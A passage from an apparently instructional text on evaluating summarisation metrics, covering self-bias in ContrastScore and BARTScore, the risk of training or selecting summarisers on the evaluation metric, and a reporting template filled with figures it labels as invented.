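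Wang and colleagues report no test of self-bias, and there is good reason to doubt that ContrastScore would remove it. Their expert and amateur models come from the same family, because models from different families split text into different tokens. If both models give a token the same probability *p*, the weighted difference is 0.9*p*, and its logarithm is log *p* − 0.105. Every such token's score falls by the same amount, so the subtraction does not reduce any preference that the two models share. ContrastScore is worth considering for reducing length bias, but a Llama version should go through the same audit as BARTScore before it is used to rank Llama summaries.

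### Training or selecting systems on the metric

If a system is optimized for a metric, for example by generating several summaries and keeping the one with the best BARTScore, it has an advantage that checking for shared model families would not reveal.

Ye and colleagues trained summarisers on two metrics at once, SummaC and SBERTScore, which compares sentence embeddings of the summary and the source. Their method has four steps:

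1. The summariser writes two similar summaries of a document, for example the two most probable ones from beam search.
2. Both metrics score the pair.
3. A filter discards the pair if the metrics disagree about which summary is better, which happened in 27% to 37% of cases.
4. Training raises the probability of the better summary relative to the other.

They then evaluated the systems with other metrics, as they should. On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 and its FactCC score from 65.7 to 83.3. Using two metrics was safer than using one. Llama 3.2 started at 86.1, fell to 84.3 in one setting that used SummaC alone, and reached 88.7 in the best setting with both metrics and the filter.

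It is hard to say how much of BART's gain is real. SummaC-Conv, the version used here, works sentence by sentence like AlignScore and shares training data with FactCC. A system trained on SummaC could therefore do well on all three metrics for the same superficial reasons. BART's BARTScore rose only from −3.69 to −3.63. A ChatGPT judge found fewer factual errors after training, but in seven of eight comparisons it preferred summaries from ordinary fine-tuning for overall quality. Without human consistency labels, a large gain in AlignScore doesn't show that the summaries' accuracy improved as much.

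*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) sets a good example. It uses one metric solely to select translations, evaluates the results with five others, and adds human evaluation for one language pair. For summaries, this would mean never reporting BARTScore as the main result for a system trained or selected using BARTScore.

### A reporting template

The entries below use the invented figures from this section. A real report would also state the BARTScore settings, such as direction and checkpoint.

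| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Overlap | System A is BART-base and the main evaluator is BART-large. All systems and both evaluators share CNN/DailyMail fine-tuning. |
| Decoding | Beam search for every system |
| Use of metrics in development | None for system A; SummaC selected system B's training data |
| BART's lead under each evaluator | 0.40 with BART, −0.20 with T5, in standard units |
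| Difference between the leads | 0.60 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.89, 1,000 resamples of 100 documents) |
| Human check | BART ahead by 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) on 100 random documents |
| Confounds | Average length and density of each system's summaries, and the difference between the leads after controlling for length, density and probability under GPT-2 |
| Effect on the ranking | BART and T5 change places depending on the evaluator, so the scores don't establish which is more consistent |
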